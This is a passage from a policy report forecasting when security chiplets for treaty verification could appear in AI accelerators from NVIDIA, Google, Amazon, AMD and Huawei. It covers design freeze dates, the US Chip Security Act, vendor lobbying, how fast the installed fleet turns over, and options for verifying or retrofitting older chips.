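SMIC could make the die instead. An observing die would not use the scarce capacity SMIC needs for Ascend compute dies. An in-line die with fast links would use some of it, though for now the shortage of HBM would keep this from reducing Ascend output. Foreign governments would then have to trust a part made in a Chinese factory, and the sampling and resident inspections that Aarne and Petrie propose would have to take place at SMIC and at the firms that package Huawei's chips. China would presumably ask for the same access in Taiwan.

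If every package carried two rival dies, each bloc would still have to accept the other's, and Huawei would still depend on a foreign supplier. The more likely compromise is a single published design that each bloc manufactures for its own accelerators and the other bloc inspects. Huawei's date would then depend on a second production line, with its own test chips and delays. A treaty could cover NVIDIA's chips a year or two before Huawei's, if China and the United States both tolerated the gap.

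### The earliest generation still open

The table puts these calendars together with the freeze dates worked out earlier. It makes the following assumptions:

- The die is in-line, so the vendor freezes the package 30 months before volume shipment.
- "Settled" means that the vendor has the details it needs for the freeze or, if it refuses to plan around an unfinished die, that the die is ready for production.
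- Factories can supply the security die by the time the accelerator goes into assembly.
- Vendors keep launching once a year, mostly in the last four months. Beyond the announced generations, the dates are extrapolations.
- The vendor wants the die and doesn't drop it when problems arise.

| Vendor | Recent generation | Announced next | Package and who assembles it | Probably past freeze | Die settled by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
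|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Rubin (2026) | Rubin Ultra (2027), Feynman (2028) | Two compute dies, separate input-output dies, eight HBM stacks; TSMC | Rubin Ultra, Feynman | Feynman's successor (2030) | 2031 refresh or 2032 architecture | 2032 architecture |
| Google | TPU v7 (2025) | No long-range roadmap | Compute dies and HBM on an interposer; TSMC, through Broadcom | TPUs due before mid-2029 | TPU of late 2030, or late 2031 for training chips | TPU of late 2031 | TPU of late 2032, or late 2033 for training chips |
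| Amazon | Trainium3 (2025) | No long-range roadmap | Compute dies and HBM on an interposer; TSMC | Trainiums due before mid-2029 | Trainium of late 2030 | Trainium of late 2031 | Trainium of late 2032 |
| AMD | MI400 series (2026) | MI500 (2027), MI600 (2028) | Compute dies stacked on base dies, with HBM; TSMC | MI500, MI600 | 2030 series | 2031 series | 2032 series |
| Huawei | Ascend 950 (2026) | 960 (2027), 970 (2028), 980 (2029) | Two compute dies, with HBM or slower memory; probably Chinese firms | 960, 970 | Ascend 990 (2030) | 2031 chip | 2032 chip |

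The dates are almost the same in every row because every vendor launches about once a year and the table assumes a 30-month freeze period for all of them. Google might need less time. Huawei might need more, since the Ascend 990 will be its first accelerator with stacked logic, and its engineers would have to meet a foreign government's requirements at the same time. If the Ascend 980 launches in late 2029, its design can still be changed today, but it would freeze around mid-2027.

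TSMC packages the chips of four of the five vendors, which together accounted for about 96% of the compute at the end of 2025. Engineers who qualify a security die for one TSMC package would learn much of what they need for the others, although each accelerator would need its own floorplan and tests.

An observing die on a slow link could in principle arrive a generation earlier, in 2029 instead of 2030, because the vendor can add it until about 20 months before shipment. The security die is then the bottleneck, because at OpenTitan's pace its design would have to be finished by the end of 2027, with only manufacturing and testing left. NVIDIA would also have to decide by about February 2027 to include the link if its 2029 refresh reuses Feynman's compute die, because that die would already need it.

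NVIDIA's row has the most important date in the table. For a launch in October 2030, the freeze falls around April 2028. If states decided in January 2027 and the work took as long as in the middle estimate, engineers would settle the details in November 2027, five months before the freeze. The security die would go into production in July 2030, about three months before the accelerator's launch, so a production delay of a few months would miss the launch. If NVIDIA then declined to add the die to a refresh, the next chance at the vendor with two-thirds of the world's compute would be the 2032 architecture, two years later.

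NVIDIA's past delays suggest moving its dates back a little, so early 2031 is a better guess than October 2030 for volume shipment. Such a delay rarely creates another chance to add a security die, because it usually comes after the design freeze, when engineers are trying to get the existing design to work.

Huawei's habit of moving launches earlier has the opposite effect, which is also bad for a treaty. Huawei moved the 960's training version three quarters earlier, which would have moved the deadline for adding any new die earlier by the same amount. If it did the same with the Ascend 990, the launch would move to early 2030, and a die settled at the end of 2027 would miss it.

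## Laws, customers and vendor resistance: what could speed up or delay adoption

A vendor with a free place in its package has little reason to fill it with a treaty die. No large customer seems to have asked for one, and the vendor would have to pay for the space, the testing and the extra failed packages. Governments will probably have to push for it, by passing laws or setting conditions on where the vendor may sell. The closest measure so far is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling.

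### What the Chip Security Act would require, and when

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes computers with NVIDIA chips are being smuggled. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to China or another restricted country.

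The fullest recent text is the amendment Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Its deadlines run from enactment, assumed here to be 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
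| Commerce completes its first assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the enhanced mechanisms | Within 2 years of the assessment | By December 2030 |

The Act is very likely to become law. House and Senate leaders agreed to put it into the annual defence authorisation bill along with two other chip bills, and Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal 2026, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so the deadlines may still change.

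The terms of the Chip Security Act have already changed once, in the industry's favour. The original version from May 2025, U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms and set the assessment of further ones for one year after enactment. That July, U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the 180 days to a year and removed the words "outfitted with". Later versions only require the chip to be "secured by" a mechanism, and an inspector's visit to the data centre can meet that requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the further requirements also went from compulsory to optional, and that in the worst case they might come four years after enactment. Rehman has no legal training, but the June text supports that reading.

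### What software can meet and what needs new silicon

Under the June text, Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic inspections of the data centre;
- statements from a company with an American headquarters that it still controls all its chips;
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

None of these needs a new part in the package. The text also says it does not direct Commerce to mandate a kill switch or a location check that requires physical changes to the hardware. But it does not forbid Commerce from requiring either, so a determined Commerce Secretary might argue that a security die was an "enhanced" mechanism, especially since the assessment has to cover ways of preventing tampering, though vendors would surely contest that argument.

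A treaty needs more than the Act does:

| Task | With existing accelerators | With a security die |
|---|---|---|
| Show which country an accelerator is in | Firmware location checks or inspections | Harder to fake |
| Count the operations in a training run | Only if the other side trusts the vendor's counters and firmware | An observing die signs the counts, though it may still rely on the vendor's counters |
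| Check a declared workload | Partly, by repeating samples on separate trusted computers | An in-line die can also tie the samples to the real traffic |
| Show that nobody has tampered with the hardware | Seals, cameras and inspections | The die's own sensors add evidence from inside the package |

The Act leaves out much of the hardware that a treaty would have to cover. It does not apply to accelerators in the United States, whose companies own most of the world's compute. It excludes network switches, some of which might need trusted hardware too. It also exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them, such as TSMC.

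If an export rule required a security chiplet, accelerators sold to American data centres might carry it too, because a vendor would rather build one package than two. But NVIDIA has made special versions for particular markets before and could do so again.

The timetable is also a poor fit for hardware. If Commerce named a die in December 2028 and engineers already had its details, the first NVIDIA generation that could still include it would be the 2031 refresh or the 2032 architecture. If NVIDIA waited for a final rule in December 2030, an in-line die would ship between mid-2033 and mid-2034, even if the die was ready when the rule came out. If a rule took effect before the package freeze allowed a hardware change, vendors could comply only with software.

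### Whether vendors can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and cosponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives said in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said that NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

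Foster's account is second-hand and comes from someone who wants the bill to pass, but NVIDIA's products are consistent with it. In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres, and described it as opt-in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software.

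In about a year, a software location check went from an optional product to a condition of business for one group of customers. No law required it, though Congress was about to pass one. This is good evidence that location checks are feasible at some level of reliability. We can infer little from it about whether they would withstand an owner who controls the servers and wants to deceive the checks, and the association may have had that harder standard in mind.

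The tool also covers few chips so far. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about 1% of the compute NVIDIA will produce in 2026 if each GPU equals two or three H100s. The new rule leaves out American neoclouds and doesn't mention the large cloud companies, which hold most of the compute.

For a treaty die, I'd expect the success of Fleet Intelligence to cut both ways.

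Software tracking gets customers used to reporting on their hardware, which could speed up the adoption of security chiplets. It also gives lawmakers a reason to think the problem is solved without new hardware, which could delay adoption, and this effect looks stronger at the moment. When legislators proposed tracking devices on the processors, NVIDIA opposed the idea and developed software instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

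Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect. Firmware could do this too, but an owner with physical access has years to attack it, so the bill would be a stronger reason to build new silicon. The Chip Security Act will have taken about 19 months from introduction to law. At the same speed, a bill introduced in January 2027 would pass around August 2028, four months after NVIDIA's likely design freeze for an in-line die in its 2030 architecture, though an observing die could still be included in that generation.

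### The case against a built-in die

NVIDIA has argued that hardware controls make chips less safe. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers would use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a serious concern because if every vendor used the same security die, one flaw in it would affect nearly every new accelerator in the world. If the die could also stop the chip, anyone who stole enough firmware signing keys could shut down a country's AI services.

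A treaty die would differ from the secret backdoor that NVIDIA has objected to, since both blocs would know the design and could inspect it. A public design can still have flaws, and OpenTitan's needed hardening after outside tests. If the die could only observe the accelerator and not stop it, a flaw would do less damage, but the die would still hold records of customers' training runs that would be useful to competitors.

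China's objections have already cost NVIDIA business. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip NVIDIA designed to comply with American export rules. NVIDIA denied that the chip had a backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against tracking features. When Congress moved to add the chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

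These objections are to tracking that the United States controls, and China might view a die differently if its own engineers had approved it. But if Commerce mandated an American die first, Chinese negotiators would later have to accept a kind of part that their government had spent years calling a backdoor.

Buyers could also turn to chips without the die. Huawei can't supply many of them soon, and NVIDIA has less to lose in China than it did in 2025. Faisal reports that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips last quarter. A more practical option for reluctant buyers is the last generation made without the die, and a mandate announced two or three years ahead would give them time to stock up. Others might choose a vendor that the rule didn't cover, unless it applied to all vendors at once.

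The June text would require Commerce to assess foreign chips every year. It would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and other export powers had not solved the problem. If Huawei's output grew quickly after 2030, vendors could cite that growth to argue for a waiver.

Vendors also lobby, with mixed results. In 2025 NVIDIA, with the White House's support, got a similar export measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says NVIDIA spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) again argued for leaving chip rules out, but in 2026 the leaders of both chambers kept them in. The defence bill is annual, so the 2025 defeat delayed supporters by about 12 months.

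### What could make a vendor want it

Market access is the strongest commercial reason to add a security chiplet. Under the June text, Commerce's first report to Congress must include any recommendations for looser export rules on chips with security mechanisms. If the rules were loosened, a vendor could sell accelerators with the chiplet in countries where it could not sell them without one, and customers there would have a reason to prefer them.

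China is the biggest closed market. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, which means until at least mid-2028 if it becomes law this December. If Congress then made a security die a condition of reopening the market, NVIDIA would have a large incentive to build one. But China would also have to accept the die, so a design that both governments approved would be worth far more to NVIDIA than one that only Washington trusted.

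### How the Trusted Platform Module became standard

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component in PCs that stores keys and records which software the machine started. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the group behind it in 1999, and PC makers started to deploy it in 2003. For more than a decade it was optional and found mostly in business machines.

The group's successor published version 2.0 of the TPM standard in April 2014. Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in new models of Windows 10 PC from July 2016, 27 months later, and then required it for Windows 11, released in October 2021. Nearly all new Windows PCs now have one, but when Windows 11 came out, five years after the rule for new models, many PCs already in use still had no TPM 2.0 or had it switched off.

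The main lesson from the TPM is that a gatekeeper can spread adoption. A published standard got the TPM into some PCs, and Microsoft, which every PC maker depended on, got it into the rest. Accelerators have no exact equivalent of Microsoft, but TSMC and the five American companies that own most of the compute come close. TSMC packages nearly all accelerators, though the Act exempts it. The five companies could make a security chiplet a condition of purchase.

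Buyers of AI accelerators have less reason to want a treaty-verification chiplet than PC buyers had to want a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM protects its owner's data, for example by holding the key to an encrypted disk, whereas the chiplet would give outsiders information about what the owner is doing.

Twenty-seven months is also too optimistic for a chiplet. A TPM can be a cheap chip on the motherboard, connected by a slow link, so PC makers could add one without changing the processor. Many didn't add a chip at all, because Intel and AMD provided the same functions in firmware on their processors, and Microsoft accepted that. Accelerator vendors would also use firmware if a rule only described what the hardware must be able to do, so a treaty that needs an independent die must explicitly require one.

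China developed its own version of the TPM, and version 2.0 of the international standard supports Chinese encryption algorithms, so Chinese companies can make compatible parts. This is a modest precedent for a shared design that each bloc manufactures for itself.

### What each force is worth in months

The table gives estimates of how much each factor would change the date of the first accelerator with a security die. The 32-month and 6-month figures come from the earlier schedules for an in-line die, and the effects on Huawei and on buyers are judgements.

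| Force | Effect on the first shipment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Act as drafted in June | None | Software and inspections satisfy it |
| Commerce requires a die as an enhanced mechanism | Decision comes 24 to 48 months after enactment | The Act's deadlines |
| A law or purchase commitment persuades the vendor to plan around an unfinished die | 32 months earlier | Month 46 instead of month 78 |
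| A law makes NVIDIA use refreshes as well as new architectures | 6 months earlier on average | Average wait of 36 months instead of 42 |
| Industry negotiates longer deadlines | 6 to 12 months later | Changes to the Act since May 2025 |
| Lobbyists get a mandate removed from one defence bill | 12 months later | The Gain AI Act |
| The vendor drops the die from one generation | 12 months later, or 24 if it waits for a new architecture | NVIDIA's launch calendar |
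| China insists on making its own dies | 12 to 24 months later for Huawei, none for others if the treaty allows a gap | Judgement |
| Buyers avoid accelerators with the die | Little change in the date, but lower coverage | Huawei's small output |

These effects interact, so they can't simply be added. A law strong enough to make a vendor reserve space for the die early would also make the vendor less likely to drop it later, and an industry that won longer deadlines might not fight the mandate itself.

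The largest saving, 32 months, depends on vendors reserving space for an unfinished die, and nothing in the Chip Security Act would make them do so. A vendor would reserve the space only if it expected to be unable to sell the accelerator without the die, or if a government agreed to pay for the space whether or not the die arrived. This guarantee could be fairly cheap, since an observing die needs less than 1% of the interposer, but a government would have to offer it before the package freeze and probably before the treaty was signed.

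## How fast new chips replace the installed fleet, and what can be done about old ones

When a vendor ships its first accelerator with a security chiplet, customers will already have been buying accelerators without one for years. These older chips will stay in the installed fleet until their owners retire them. How long they remain a significant share of its compute depends mostly on how fast the fleet grows.

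### Growth alone

Suppose the fleet's compute grows by a factor *G* each year, operators retire nothing, and from some date every new accelerator has a chiplet. After *t* years the fleet is *G*ᵗ times its original size, and the original accelerators are still in it. The coverage share, or the fraction of compute in packages with a working chiplet, is therefore:

share = 1 − *G*⁻ᵗ

| Growth of the fleet per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
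|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 23% | 41% | 54% |
| 1.5× | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.3× | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.5× | 60% | 84% | 94% |

Petrie and Aarne took the 2.3× figure from an older Epoch AI estimate for NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now puts growth at about 2.5× a year since 2024, measured by the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the fleet eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5× is a fair value for *G* today.

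Growth of 2.5× a year is probably too high an estimate for the 2030s. Growth has slowed from about 6× in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Five more years at 2.5× would make the fleet almost 100 times larger. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. The slower rates in the table, 1.3× and 1.5×, are assumptions.

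The leading developers may reach high coverage sooner than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If their compute grew as fast, coverage would reach 75% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI within a year. They could not sustain this for long, because Epoch AI expects that the top labs may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, and their growth would then depend on total chip production. Old accelerators would also be slow to leave. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

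### Partial adoption, a slow ramp and retirement

If only a fraction *a* of new compute has the chiplet, the share of all compute that has it is *a* × (1 − *G*⁻ᵗ), which cannot exceed *a*. A treaty that covered only NVIDIA and Google, which supplied about 86% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, could not bring that share above about 86% unless the two companies' share of supply grew.

Vendors will also take time to move all their production to the new design. Suppose the chiplet is in 4% of new compute in the first year, 33% in the second, 75% in the third and 100% in the fourth, the same proportions as in the earlier example of a 100-unit fleet. The fractions without a chiplet (0.96 + 0.67 + 0.25) add up to 1.88, which is roughly the delay in years that the ramp causes. The exact delay is longer, 2.0 years if the fleet grows 1.3× a year and 2.2 years at 2.5×, because production is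 larger in the later years of the ramp, when some accelerators still lack the chiplet.

Retirement works in the treaty's favour. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. If sales have long grown by a factor *G* a year and every accelerator runs for exactly *L* years, the share becomes:

share = (1 − *G*⁻ᵗ) / (1 − *G*⁻ᴸ)

Coverage reaches 100% when *t* equals *L*. Retiring old accelerators makes little difference when the fleet is growing fast. In a fleet that grew 2.5× a year and never retired anything, accelerators more than five years old would account for only 1% of the compute. At 1.3× they would account for 27%, so retiring them makes a big difference. If the fleet stopped growing, coverage would rise by 20 percentage points a year with a five-year life.

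| Assumptions | 2.5× growth, after 2 years | 2.5×, after 4 years | 1.3× growth, after 2 years | 1.3×, after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiplet in all new accelerators, none retired | 84% | 97% | 41% | 65% |
| Chiplet in 86% of new compute | 72% | 84% | 35% | 56% |
| Four-year ramp | 21% | 81% | 8% | 41% |
| Retirement after five years | 85% | 98% | 56% | 89% |
| All three together | 18% | 71% | 10% | 49% |

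The ramp matters most in the first two years, whatever the growth rate. After that, slow growth is the bigger problem.

Service life could also change. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work new chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, or about tenfold over five years. Operators short of electricity would therefore have a strong reason to replace old accelerators early, while operators short of chips would keep them running.

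### A high share leaves the old accelerators where they were

At 2.5× growth, coverage reaches 94% in three years even if every old accelerator stays in use. It rises only because the rest of the fleet grows.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, over 900 times the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3. If vendors had put chiplets in every accelerator from that month on, and the fleet had then grown a hundredfold, chiplets would cover 99% of its compute. Owners who kept their old accelerators could still do 900 training runs the size of Llama 3's at once.

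Compute without a chiplet still grows during a ramp, as in the earlier example. With the four-year ramp and 2.5× growth, it would be about seven times as large at the end as at the start. If the first chiplet ships a year late, the old fleet is also 2.5 times larger when coverage begins, although the percentages in later years follow the same path.

The treaty's purpose determines whether the share or the absolute amount matters more. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which the developers with the most compute keep the most capable models as long as everyone has access to the same efficiency improvements. If states only want to stop a secret project from overtaking the declared ones, a high coverage share is good evidence that no secret project can.

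A treaty that bans models above a fixed level of capability is harder to protect. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Over a five-year service life, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 240, so old accelerators would become more useful for cheating as they aged.

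The cheat would not need to keep all the chips in one building either. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers are finding ways to train with slower connections between sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

### Capping chip production slows coverage

States worried enough about AI to verify its training might also want to limit accelerator production. A limit would slow growth in the share of compute a treaty could verify, because that share rises mainly as new chips are made.

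If the fleet grew 2.5× in the year before a cap, that year's production was 60% of the fleet. The table starts from that share and assumes every new accelerator has a chiplet. Its second row uses a figure from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the next few years of AI. The forecast projected that compute would grow 2.25× a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from larger production volumes.

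| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Number of chips frozen, but each year's chips 1.35× better | 45% | 66% | 77% |
| Total compute produced per year frozen | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| Total compute produced per year halved | 23% | 38% | 47% |
| Fleet frozen, with an old unit scrapped for each new one | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting the size of the fleet instead of annual production (last row). Vendors could keep their factories running, but owners would have to scrap one old H100-equivalent for every new one they installed. The whole fleet would have chiplets after about 20 months. Owners would lose a lot of working hardware, and inspectors would have to watch its destruction, so this seems realistic only if governments were badly frightened or compensated the owners.

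A production cap would be more useful before the first chiplet ships than after, because it would limit the number of accelerators that never get one.

### Verifying accelerators that have no chiplet

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long most of the alternatives would take, as listed in the table. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they report low confidence in most of the estimates. The figure for the enclosure alone comes from Petrie and Aarne.

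| Option | Lead time | What it can show | What a die in the package would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Under 1 year | The accelerator is idle | Let the owner keep using it |
| Registration and inspection | Under 1 year | Where declared accelerators are | Show what they compute |
| Limits on network bandwidth | 1–2 years | A group of accelerators can't join a large training run | Allow uses that need more bandwidth |
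| Power meters and other sensors | 1–3 years | Roughly how hard the accelerators are working | Record the work from inside the package |
| Plug-in processor or network card, with an enclosure | 1–3 years | Memory contents or network traffic | Stay attached if someone moves the accelerator |
| Tamper-evident enclosure alone | 1–3 years | Whether someone has opened the server | Protect a much smaller area |

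Inspectors can easily check that old accelerators are shut down by looking at a site's power draw, or by using cameras if only some of the servers are off. Shutdown also removes less of the fleet's compute the later it happens. Under the simple growth model, old accelerators provide 40% of the fleet's compute after one year if it grows 2.5× a year, but only 6% after three. At 1.3× growth they still provide 46% after three years, and few governments would agree to switch off that much. Waiting for the share to fall also gives a cheat several years to use the old accelerators first.

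Under a registration scheme, owners would declare how many accelerators they have and where. This would be easier because a few large owners hold most of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has mapped 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's compute. Inspectors could check a random sample of machines at each site. If 1% of a site's declared accelerators were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would reveal this 95% of the time.

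That calculation assumes that the serial numbers are on real accelerators. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The men are accused of a scheme that replaced equipment that had already left with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works and to check the stickers for tampering. They also suggest asking owners to return particular chips at short notice, which is hard if the chip is in another country.

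They think these methods could be in place in about a year, with signal-delay checks as a first alarm and visits only for suspicious cases. Aarne and Petrie want a registry even if new accelerators have security hardware, to stop anyone from stockpiling older ones in undeclared data centres. A registry can't list accelerators that their owners hide, and chiplets in other accelerators would not reveal them. Finding them takes intelligence work, whistleblowers and sales records.

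### Measuring from outside the server

Sensors can partly show how owners use declared accelerators. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that works from high-resolution power readings, which are hard to fake without changing the hardware but also hard to interpret. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training keeps chips 40% busy on average, and inference, the running of finished models, keeps them 20% busy. An owner could slow a secret training run until it looked like inference. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept.

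One proposal is to make deception harder by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would watch an approved workload run, record its pattern of power use and network activity, and then leave. They would need to return only if later readings drifted from that pattern or the owner introduced a new kind of workload. It is still unclear how much the readings vary for the same workload, so this method could produce many false alarms.

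Limiting bandwidth avoids the problem of interpretation. Operators would divide their accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text inference would still work well, because the groups would exchange little more than text. Large training runs would become impractical, because they need to move far more data between groups. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. But image and video inference might also suffer, and progress in training over slow links could make the limit ineffective.

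For a treaty that restricts only large training runs, this looks like the best of the quick options. But it can't count the operations in a permitted run or confirm that a declared workload is the real one, and those two checks are the main reasons to want a chiplet.

### Fitting security hardware to old accelerators

The simplest retrofit is a processor on a card in one of the server's expansion slots. Petrie and Aarne note that trays in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks have eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read the accelerator's memory directly, so the processor could take snapshots of that memory and compare them with the declared workload.

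The readings pass through other parts of the server on the way, so a sophisticated owner might substitute false ones. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the server's operator, also blocked this kind of access. A security processor could instead replace the server's removable management module, which is easier to swap. But that module is not on the main data path either, so this approach has the same weakness.

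A modified network card is harder to fool because the traffic between servers has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising part for an outside group to modify. Amazon already replaces the standard network card in its NVIDIA racks with its own, so the card can come from a different company. But the big cloud companies have built their own network hardware and protocols, and changing them would be expensive. The card also misses traffic inside a group of directly linked accelerators, as an in-line chiplet on the network link would.

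Both kinds of retrofit have a weakness that the chiplet does not, because the owner can move the accelerator to another server with ordinary parts. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible or electronic signs if someone opens it, would expose the removal. It can surround one accelerator, a tray or a whole rack.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit closely around a particular chip, but they make repairs awkward. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 19% for a tray of four and 98% for a rack of 72. Inspectors would have to be present every time someone opened a rack, or operators would have to install spares and leave broken accelerators in place. The enclosure also has to let coolant or air through without giving an attacker a way in. Older designs are not guaranteed to be secure, since some Cold War seals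 can reportedly be beaten.

Scher and Thiergart estimate 1 to 3 years for a secure processor and enclosure. For a version that only reports the accelerator's location, they suggest 1 to 2 years of development and a year to manufacture and fit the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. If it isn't, they expect that accelerator designers would have to build the hardware into new products, leaving old ones as they are. Their range overlaps with Scher and Thiergart's 1 to 3 years, but this is weak support because Scher and Thiergart drew on an earlier version of the same design. All the estimates count from the start of serious work.

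Labour is unlikely to be the bottleneck. At an assumed two hours per tray of four, about 2,500 technicians could work through ten million accelerators in a year. Manufacturing millions of enclosures and finding the accelerators would be harder.

A retrofit would help most if the fleet grew slowly. Suppose every new accelerator had a chiplet, and the five American companies that own 71% of the compute retrofitted all their old accelerators. If the fleet grew 1.3× a year, 87% of the world's compute would have some kind of verification hardware after three years, compared with 54% from chiplets alone. If it grew 2.5× a year, the retrofit would raise the share only from 94% to 98%.

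### Whether to start outside the chip

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six separate ways to verify an agreement. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on devices outside the chip (network taps and sensors), and three on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work). Their comparison supports starting outside the chip, though they don't prescribe an order.

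The main argument for external devices is that they may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, since some could be fitted to insecure AI chips that states would otherwise have to replace. Engineers can also design these devices purely for security, and both sides of a treaty can vet them, whereas features inside a chip come from a supplier that one side may not trust.

That last objection is weaker against a security chiplet than against the features Baker and colleagues discuss, such as a vendor's own secure boot, because both blocs could inspect the chiplet or even make their own copies. The objection still applies to an observing die that signs whatever the vendor's counters report.

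Baker and colleagues also see limits to off-chip methods. They think on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margins of error, and that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Taps and sensors also need small, trusted computing clusters to analyse their data, and nobody has built these clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that an adversary could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances a good deal.

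Supporters of chiplets can accept most of this and reply that the chiplet could be added later. Scher and Thiergart favour starting with a separate secure processor beside the accelerator, then building the security into new AI chips in perhaps three to five years. Petrie and Aarne say that the circuits, code and algorithms from a network card could later be reused in a processor elsewhere in the system. The rules for signing firmware would carry over too, but the packaging would need new work, since building a network card doesn't teach engineers how to place a chiplet on the interposer or link it to the compute die.

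The order is therefore reasonable as long as the two efforts overlap. If governments spent three years proving that a retrofit works before asking vendors to reserve space for a chiplet, the number of accelerators without a chiplet would be 16 times larger at 2.5× annual growth, and about twice as large at 1.3×. Reserving the space early would be less of a burden than dealing with those additional accelerators.

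Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could make the delay matter less by fitting the external hardware to new accelerators too, before they leave the factory. If the enclosures were secure enough, the chiplet might hardly be needed. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. If it were $10,000, breaking into 16,000 accelerators, as many as Meta used for Llama 3, would cost $160 million. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions to evade a treaty. A state that cheated would also have to hide the damage from inspectors, which could be harder than paying for the break-ins.

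## A worked forecast of the share of global compute a treaty could verify

The forecast assumes, as a starting point, that governments and vendors commit to security chiplets in January 2027, although they show no sign of doing so next month. It estimates the share of the world's compute that would sit in packages with a working chiplet at the end of each year from 2029 to 2036, and then the smaller share that a treaty could verify.

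### How large the fleet is now

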